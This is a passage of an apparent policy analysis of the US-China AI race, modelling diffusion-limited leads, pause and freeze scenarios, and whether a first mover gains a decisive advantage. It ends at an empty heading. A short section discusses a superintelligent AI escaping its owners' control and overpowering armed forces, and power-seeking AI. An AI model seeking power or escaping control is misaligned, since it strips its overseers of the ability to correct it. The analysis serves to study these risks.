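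Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a break when loss does. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better could raise benchmark results without changing the loss. This hypothesis leaves open which measure is the better guide to research ability.

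Over the longer record, AI progress seems to have sped up once rather than continually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since those models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced at a steady rate, more than twice as fast as models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI.

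A comment by nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) applies this to the METR findings. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If progress were compounding, the frontier should have sped up twice and be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reasoning training.

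AI models are also less capable at real work than benchmark trends suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to check benchmark-based projections of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The projected lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two sides. Anthropic's pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps is probably wrong. But compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace, and Davidson thinks the question "could still go either way". That seems right, because the evidence for faster progress is clearer than the evidence for self-reinforcing progress, and one year of data can't distinguish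 a one-time increase from the start of continuing acceleration.

Even if gains from automated AI research compound strongly, they would widen the US lead only to the extent that China could not share in them. Chinese labs can also automate their research, using models a few months older, and they can copy what American labs discover through automation.

### Why diffusion limits the lead

Gan's model gives the follower two sources of progress:

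Follower's speed = *a* + *δ* × *G*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Publication, hiring, distillation and theft all contribute to *δ*. A follower that is far behind can copy many solutions, but as it catches up it has fewer left to copy and must eventually do almost all the work itself.

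In the full model, both countries' research speeds up as their compute grows and their models improve. We can see the main result more easily by holding speeds constant. If the leader advances at speed *v*, the gap changes each month by *v* − *a* − *δG*. It settles where this is zero, at *G* = (*v* − *a*) / *δ*. The leader covers that distance in *G*/*v* months, so:

Calendar lag = (1 − *a*/*v*) / *δ*

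The fraction *a*/*v* can't fall below zero however fast the leader goes, so the lag can't exceed 1/*δ*. Gan's fitted *δ* of 0.106 puts the limit at about 9.4 months. The table applies the formula to several compute leads, assuming research speed grows with the square root of compute.

| Compute lead | Leader's research speed, relative to follower's | Calendar lag, *δ* = 0.106 | Calendar lag, *δ* = 0.053 |
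|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 | 4.4 months | 8.8 months |
| 9 to 1 | 3.0 | 6.3 months | 12.5 months |
| 28 to 1 | 5.3 | 7.6 months | 15.3 months |
| No limit | No limit | 9.4 months | 18.8 months |

Halving diffusion doubles the lag, while tripling the compute lead from 9 to 28 adds little more than a month to it. So a leader who wants a much longer lead must cut diffusion as well as add compute. At the fitted rate, the gap then takes about six and a half months to move halfway to its new level.

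The limit applies only to the lag in months, so the difference in ability can still grow. If automated research doubled the leader's speed, a nine-month lag would amount to twice as much progress.

Gan estimated *δ* by fitting the model to a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, rather than by measuring it. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the limit is sensitive to them. With constant speeds and the same twelve-month catch-up time, a starting lag of four months would give a limit of about 4 months, and a lag of eight would give about 14. China's fourteen-month lag in May 2024 was already longer than the 9.4-month limit. The general shape of the result is therefore more believable than the 9.4-month figure.

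The assumption that diffusion rises in proportion to the gap could also be wrong. Davidson notes that many algorithmic improvements might work only at large scale. If so, a follower short of chips might learn an idea but be unable to use it. A compute lead would then itself reduce diffusion, and adding compute would lengthen the calendar lag by more than the table shows.

### If the United States stopped alone

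Catch-up time is the number of months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Once the leader halts, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of what remains. With constant speeds, solving for the date when the gap reaches zero gives:

Catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

In Gan's full model, a leader six months ahead can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, because diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first and then runs out. This supports the suggestion in *America First* that an American slowdown would also slow China.

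A larger compute lead lengthens catch-up time more than the calendar lag. If the gap has settled before the leader stops, the formula for catch-up time simplifies to ln(*v*/*a*) / *δ*, which has no upper limit. At the fitted *δ*, catch-up takes 5.9 months with a compute lead of 3.5, 10.3 months with a lead of 9, and 15.7 months with a lead of 28. Going from 9 to 28 adds more than five months of possible pause but only 1.4 months to the calendar lag, so a government that watches only the lag would miss most of the benefit.

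The twelve-month result depends on a follower that is very weak on its own. Its own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's speed at the same capability, which is what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would provide. That is a compute lead of about 58 to one, far more than the United States has. Gan also tests stronger followers, keeping each six months behind. The compute leads below are calculated using the square-root rule.

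| Follower's own research, relative to leader's | Implied compute lead | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 58 to 1 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 14 to 1 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 6 to 1 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 2 to 1 | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | Equal | 0% | 4.4 months |

If the leader freezes with a six-month lead, interpolation suggests that the follower would catch up in about eight and a half months at the national compute ratio of nine to one, and in about seven months at the 3.5-to-one ratio between leading laboratories. These are better guesses than 12 months, though they still depend on the square-root rule. A follower with equal compute would catch up in less than six months because its compute keeps growing while the leader's does not.

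The leader can lengthen the pause by weakening either source of the follower's progress. From the twelve-month starting point, a 10 per cent cut in the follower's own research or in diffusion adds about 0.6 months. Larger changes give these results:

- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what hardware restrictions might do, raises catch-up time to 13.3 months.
- Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.
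- Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months.

These cases start from today's gap. If the leader halved diffusion well before stopping, the gap would widen in the meantime and the pause could be longer. Gan leaves out what any of these measures would cost and whether they would work.

In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 29 per cent if America pauses for twelve months and spends the time on safety research. If diffusion is halved, the longest possible pause is about 15 months, which cuts the risk to 18 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing AI that surpasses human scientists also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, a twelve-month pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

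A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead only if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's main case, the leader needs about 0.86 per cent of its compute to do this, compared with the 50 per cent it would normally use for capability research. But the follower in that case is very weak. By the same formula, a leader with nine times the follower's compute would need about 5.6 per cent.

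The method of slowing also matters. The risk falls from 80 to 41 per cent when 25 per cent of compute is set aside for safety and only 5 per cent for capability research throughout. Requiring researchers to use models from some months earlier raises the risk to 87 per cent, and a monthly limit on risk raises it to 97 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days resembles the rule on older models, so this result counts against using it while China races. But he would combine the wait with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and Gan's test includes neither.

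### The agreement clock in a mutual freeze

A freeze on both sides keeps the gap fixed, so it can last longer than the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's model, a 12-month freeze with safety research leaves a 27 per cent risk of catastrophe, little better than the American pause alone. The advantage comes from a longer freeze, which lowers the risk to 7 per cent at 24 months. This again assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, and without that assumption the risk is 79 per cent.

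The difficulty is that compute keeps growing during the freeze. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner:

| Month when the follower starts cheating | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed to catch up | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

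An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Gan calls this shrinking time limit for finding violations the agreement clock.

To see when both countries would keep the agreement voluntarily, Gan gives each the same four payoffs. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5, cheating without a response 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Inspectors find secret work at an average rate of *m* times a month, so they catch a cheat within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

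*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. That limit allows enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month freeze, and after that at least one country would refuse to maintain enough monitoring.

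Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Change from the main case | Last month when cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
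| The leader would get 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |

Equal safety research helps by making compliance more valuable. Gan assumes it lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which reduces the window needed to 5.4 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the window falls to about 3.4 months. The result then holds only until month 31.8, because after that too little of the freeze remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

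The last row is a problem for a leader that hopes to negotiate from strength. In this model, a country that expects to do badly in a race also gets less from cooperating, because the agreement preserves the same division of control, so it is more tempted to cheat. A wider lead gives the United States more time to respond, but if it also shifts the expected division of control in its favor, it can make the agreement harder to keep.

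Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes that the time a secret American programme would need to gain a winning advantage stays at 12 months throughout the freeze. If that time shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4. With the much higher dangers from Gan's own simulation in place of the assumed ones, the threat to restart isn't believable for the first 6.1 months, because waiting is safer than racing, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

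At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to make cheating not worthwhile under these payoffs, but a government that feared the consequences of even one successful breakout would want a much higher chance of detection.

China differs from the follower in Gan's main case in two ways that have opposite effects. First, the US has only six to nine times as much compute as China today, so China's own research is probably much stronger than that follower's. Gan's results for stronger followers suggest that cooperation would then hold for only about three to six months at the main monitoring cost. Second, China's compute is unlikely to double every six months, as compute does in the model. If export controls hold, China's stock might grow by only half between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Its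 research capacity would then grow by about 22 per cent in two years, which takes three and a half months in Gan's model. If the controls leak, China's compute could grow almost fivefold, and the time for which cooperation holds would shrink much faster.

If a freeze also stopped both countries from adding chips, a secret programme started in the third year would have no more compute than one started on the first day, so inspectors would not need to get faster each year. This matters most for long agreements such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

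## Does the first country to build transformative AI gain a decisive advantage?

If the United States stopped developing AI, China would probably catch up within a year. Taking great risks to keep such a short lead makes sense only if the country that builds far more powerful AI first can use those months to gain a permanent advantage.

### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a country could have such an advantage and choose not to use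 it.

People who want to race often claim less than a decisive advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that they don't usually use Bostrom's term. Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority", which a country could have while its rivals stayed independent. Smaller advantages matter too. A company whose model is a few months ahead wins customers, and an army with better drones may win a regional war, but the loser can recover from either.

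The US monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is a borderline case under Bostrom's definition, which shows how demanding the definition is. The United States did not take over the world during those years. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities without restraint. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

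Whether the first country gains a decisive advantage also depends on the kind of AI it builds. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly every mental task. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that transformative AI might spread gradually through many economies, in which case other states could keep up. They think AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very sudden leap in military capability and also defeated nuclear deterrence. On this view, a country could build transformative AI first without gaining a decisive advantage.

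### Seven months at ten times the pace

A short lead could become a large one if AI speeds up research. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models to themselves for a time. He added that they might turn this temporary lead into a "durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, say that such a race has momentum, meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the one before.

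Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how long a lead would have to be to be decisive. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

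Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar benchmark in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive, and perhaps even a lead of months if AI improved fast enough.

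China lagged the US by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. If research became ten times faster, seven months of it would produce as much progress as 70 months did before, or nearly six years' worth.

| Pace of research, relative to before | What a seven-month lead is worth | Lead needed to be worth 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 5.8 years | 2 years |
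| 34 times | 20 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 58 years | 2.4 months |

Six years is a long time in AI, roughly the time between GPT-3 and the models of 2026. Weapons change much less in six years, and both arguments involve leads of 20 to 30 years. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month lead equals only 14 months of progress at the earlier pace. So the argument holds only if research speeds up far more than it has so far, in military technology as well as in AI.

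The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at seven months while research speeds up. Kokotajlo later decided that this assumption was the mistake in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents public discoveries, which help everyone. If both countries' research became ten times as fast overnight, the leader would still be ahead by only seven months of progress at the old speed, which the follower could now make in three weeks.

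The lead in months therefore lasts only if Chinese laboratories can't benefit from the speed-up in research right away. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research.

His review also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been sceptical of the idea. Christiano thought that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but that a company could not. So the two disagreed less about the United States as a whole than their earlier exchanges suggest.

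### From designs to weapons

Research produces designs, which a country still has to build. Bauschard writes that AI-driven drones would require minerals, components, energy, factories, trained engineers and a way to move the finished equipment to a war. A better model helps with all of these but doesn't remove the need for them.

The American missile build-up of the 1960s took about four years. If an arsenal based on new designs took as long to build, and the US had a seven-month lead, China would have equivalent designs after seven months. It would then have about 41 months to build its own weapons or find a defence before the American arsenal was complete.

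The leader may still finish first, because it also starts first. The time during which only the leader has the new weapons is:

Months of sole possession = lead + follower's building time − leader's building time

If both countries need 48 months to build the weapons, the United States would be the only one with them for seven months, starting four years from now. If China could build them in 36 months, it would have them five months before the United States (7 + 36 − 48 = −5). The 36 months are only an illustration, but Amodei warned in the same 2025 essay that if the two countries' AI were equally good, China's industrial base could help it take a commanding lead.

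AI might also speed up construction. If both countries built ten times as fast, the United States would need 4.8 months and China 3.6, and only the United States would have the arsenal for 5.8 months. For the American arsenal to be ready before China had the designs, construction would have to go about seven times as fast as in the 1960s. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build robot factories and produce drones by the billion. That could happen eventually, but ordinary industry has to build the first robot factories, and the leader may have lost its lead by then.

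Software is the main exception, since a country can use a cyberweapon almost as soon as its AI has written it. So a lead of months could matter immediately in hacking, where Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models in joint British and American tests. But the victim can disconnect or repair its systems, so the attacker would have to turn a successful attack quickly into a more permanent advantage.

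### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without fighting, by growing its economy until it produces almost all of the world's output. The research organisation Forethought examines this possibility and calls its conclusions tentative.

Today, a larger economy does not automatically grow faster. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, and growth could keep speeding up. Forethought uses this formula:

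*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate is proportional to output, so the larger economy pulls away. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output, everyone else has 40 per cent, and the two sides neither trade nor share technology. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the others have grown only two and a half times, and its share has risen to 86 per cent. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent. (The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real boom.)

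Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade grow as one bloc. To outgrow all the others combined, a country needs more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so in principle they could outgrow China.

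Forethought finds the spread of technology to other countries the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. American AI would earn the most by working with factories, machines and workers around the world. For example, German workers might follow an American model's instructions to build robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, against the wishes of American companies and allies. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop other countries copying its technology.

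A head start gives little advantage unless growth is extraordinary. If two economies start out equal and follow the same path seven months apart, the leader will be about 17 per cent larger if they grow by 30 per cent a year, and 50 per cent larger if they double every year. They would have to double every month for the leader to become 128 times as large. But a country with a large compute lead might grow faster as well as earlier. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains that if AI does most work, the capacity to run it becomes as important to an economy as labour is now.

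The US government takes large economic effects seriously. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. Another White House paper, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites an economist's view that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth". But Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect a major acceleration. Even if growth reached tens of per cent a year, as Aschenbrenner forecasts, the leader could need up to a decade to leave its rivals far behind. A lead of months would not last that long without strict limits on diffusion.

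### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The military route is faster, but China has nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq in 1991. A country may not start a war it would win if it would lose a major city. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) argues that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AI threatens deterrence, the race endangers everyone, including the winner.

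Aschenbrenner expects AI to threaten nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and cheap interceptors could shoot down the rest. He points out that Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, some readers objected that the conquistadors owed much of their success to disease and local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find local allies too.

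A country that destroyed 99 per cent of a rival's nuclear warheads in a surprise attack would still risk nuclear retaliation. If the rival had 500 warheads, five would survive. If the attacker's defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of those, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Few governments would accept that risk to become dominant, though one that expected to be conquered might.

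James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war came up earlier, argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another despite AI, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, summarise his argument that countermeasures could defeat these attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They are less confident than Fearon, and write that humans judging whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them.

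Fearon's position looks stronger for the near future, because the defender can respond to each new threat by hiding, moving or adding weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that this could change if AI made it ten times cheaper to develop and build military hardware. The leader could then build the weapons for a disarming strike faster than its rival could respond. But the foundation expects costs to fall that far only by the mid-2030s, so the leader would need an advantage that lasted for years.

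If AI really did defeat deterrence, each side would have less reason for caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race in which the winner takes everything. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize, *V*, is larger than:

*V** = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike works, *D* is the damage if it fails and *I* is the cost of launching it. With *π* at 0.9, *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must be worth more than about 12 to justify a strike. If *D* rises to 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 112, so a state has less reason to start a more destructive war. In the AI race, *D* drops out of the threshold because a state that waits doesn't prevent a catastrophe, which its rival may still cause. Neither side therefore has a reason to stop alone, however large *D* is.

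### Sabotage by a rival that expects to lose

A country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage by rivals will deter each great power from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

A saboteur could erase a seven-month lead without destroying the project, by using a cyberattack to delay it for seven months. Katzke and Futerman also think a rival might try a limited attack with conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay small. They see three situations in which a country could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they can still win. A very large project is hard to hide,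 and a rival that is far behind will not expect to win. So the larger the American lead, the more the United States would depend on China not believing that superintelligence is decisive.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not work, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely. Miles Brundage argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that the superpowers had a long time to develop the habits and agreements that stabilised the Cold War, while AI could change the balance of power in weeks or months.

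Rendall and colleagues also think a race would make war over Taiwan more likely, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Lowy Institute article cautions against attributing too much of the risk to chips, because Beijing has wanted Taiwan for about seven decades and nobody can capture a working chip industry by force. China might still prefer that nobody had those factories if it expected to lose the race.

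Slow construction increases the danger that a rival will interfere, since a leader that needs four years to turn its designs into an arsenal gives the rival four years to notice and respond. A decisive advantage is most plausible if it comes too quickly for anyone to interfere, but the leader would then also have the least time to check that its AI is safe.

### Theft of the winning model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner considers such theft the easiest way for China to win. China could steal an AI that does research and use it to start rapidly improving its own AI, perhaps with less caution. Brundage notes that OpenAI was reportedly hacked in 2023, and that a Chinese national reportedly stole AI trade secrets from Google in 2024.

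If China stole the leading US models, it would erase America's lead in models but not in computing power. With a ninth of America's computing power, China would still do research only about a third as fast, by the square-root rule, so the United States would start to pull ahead again. China would have to keep stealing new models to stay level.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that theft will get harder. Once AI does the research, hardly any humans will know the secrets, so spies will have almost nobody to recruit, and the leader's AI will also be better at stopping hackers. This is plausible for secret research methods, but competitors can still distil a model that is sold to the public. A leader that wants to keep its advantage may therefore have to limit sales and give up some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

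### Whether the winner controls what it built

All these routes assume that the AI does what its owners want. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should be especially worried about losing control of the AI, though they take no position on how likely that is. An AI able to overpower China's armed forces could probably overpower America's too. A decisive advantage also requires extremely fast progress, which in theory is when losing control is most likely. Racing leaves less time to prevent it.

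This is a strong reply to people who emphasise the power of superintelligence when discussing China but play it down when discussing safety. It is weaker against someone who thinks that controlling AI is fairly easy, though expert opinion gives that view little support. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Katja Grace goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country.

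A controlled superintelligence could still be bad for the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever directs it would gain so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive. Forethought argues that a government as open as America's might never manage the effort needed to outgrow the rest of the world economically, but that a small group that had seized power could. That group would then hold the advantage, and most Americans would have lost much of their say in how the country is run.

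### What would have to be true

For the first country to gain a decisive advantage, all of the following must hold:

1. AI speeds up military or economic progress so much that the lead is worth decades of earlier progress, and the lead doesn't shrink in the process.
2. The leader can turn that progress into real power before the follower catches up or finds a defence.
3. That power defeats nuclear deterrence, or makes the leader dominant without a war.
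4. The follower neither sabotages the project nor keeps stealing its results.
5. The leader controls its AI.
6. The leader is willing to use its advantage to stop others from catching up.

People often forget the last condition, that to stay ahead, the leading country must act against its rivals before they catch up. Gwern asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what good it does to reach powerful AI a year early and then stand by while the rival gets it too. Advocates of racing seldom say what the leader should do in that year. Kokotajlo suggested that a responsible winner might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, but China would probably regard accepting such a ban as submission.

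If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 12 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent. Very fast progress would make the first two conditions more likely to hold but the fifth less likely. On current evidence, a lead of four to nine months looks too short to be decisive unless research speeds up far more than it has. A temporary advantage in hacking, intelligence or new weapons is much more likely, and could still seriously harm the side that lacks it.

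If only some of the conditions hold, the decision changes in different ways:

| What goes wrong | What the leader gets | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The lead shrinks, or turning it into power takes too long | A temporary edge | Coming second is tolerable, so there is less reason to take risks to be first |
| Nuclear deterrence survives | Wealth and better weapons, but no control over China | The race is mainly about trade and regional wars |
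| The follower sabotages the project | A delay, or a war | The risk of war counts against racing |
| The follower steals the model | A lead in chips only | Security is worth more than speed |
| Nobody controls the AI | A catastrophe for both sides | The case for a freeze gets stronger |
| The leader won't use its advantage | A head start that runs out | Racing only delays the same rivalry |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. It finds that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, depending partly on how much the winner gains and how uncertain the outcome is. In the earlier worked example, if coming second is tolerable (worth 60 out of 100), a leader with a 90 per cent chance of ending ahead does better by racing than by freezing as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 16 per cent. That limit rises to 23 per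 cent if coming second is bad (worth 20) and to 26 per cent if it is as bad as a catastrophe. Believing in a decisive advantage therefore justifies about ten more percentage points of risk in this example. If the leader has only an even chance of ending ahead, the freeze is better in all three cases, even if racing carries no risk of catastrophe.

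## What a growing lead recommends: racing or slowing down

A country with a growing lead in AI can try to extend it further, or use some of it to proceed more cautiously. Anthropic has proposed both in response to the American lead. In May 2026 it published a plan for extending the lead to a year or two. In September its chief executive asked companies to slow down, counting on the lead to give them time to do so.

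### Anthropic's plan for 2028

The May paper describes two versions of 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to exist. In the good version, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and still gaining, so China gets the equivalent of a new American model in 2029 or 2030. In the bad version, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China more than makes up the difference by putting them to work faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic wants the US government to do three things:

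- close the gaps in export controls, including smuggling, the use of data centres abroad and sales of chip-making tools
- make clear in law that unauthorised distillation is illegal, and help companies share information about it
- promote American AI hardware and models abroad.

None of this requires American companies to build models faster. The first two policies widen the gap by holding China back, so a government could adopt them and slow its own companies too. Anthropic's case for a lead is also partly about safety. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It has little confidence in Chinese safety practices because only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

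A 24-month lead by 2028 looks very hard to achieve. The calendar lag was at most nine months in December 2026, so Chinese models were at least as good as the American models of March 2026. For the lag to reach 24 months at the end of 2028, Chinese models would have to be only as good as American models were at the end of 2026. China would have taken two years to make the progress that the United States made in about nine months. A 12-month lead is much more realistic, since China would still make 21 months of American progress in those two years.

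Diffusion makes the longer lead even harder to achieve. Under Gan's formula for the calendar lag, with a compute lead of 28 to one, a 12-month lag requires cutting diffusion by more than a third, and a 24-month lag by about two-thirds. That compute lead assumes that export controls hold.

### Pressure before talks

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, McGuire wants the United States to lengthen its lead as a way to get a safety agreement. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration, doubts that China would accept or keep serious limits while it thinks it can catch up. At the two governments' 2024 dialogue on AI safety, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

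McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. The United States could let China catch up and hope it behaves well, widen the gap through "maximum pressure", or wait for a frightening crisis. He prefers pressure, and thinks much tighter export controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then accept limits in return for even modest limits on American AI, and would be more likely to comply because it would fear that the United States could detect and punish cheating.

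McGuire's own historical example counts against this. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the first agreements followed nine months later. The United States was already far ahead in long-range missiles in 1961, so a large lead alone did not produce an agreement. The crisis apparently did, and that is closer to waiting, which McGuire rejects as irresponsible.

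Another problem is that maximum pressure could make China willing to sign a freeze but the United States unwilling. In the earlier payoff table, a follower that is losing ground wants a freeze, but the leader refuses one if it thinks the danger is low. The strategy therefore works only if American leaders still fear AI itself when they are far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and proposes using the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal instead.

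### What American officials said in 2026

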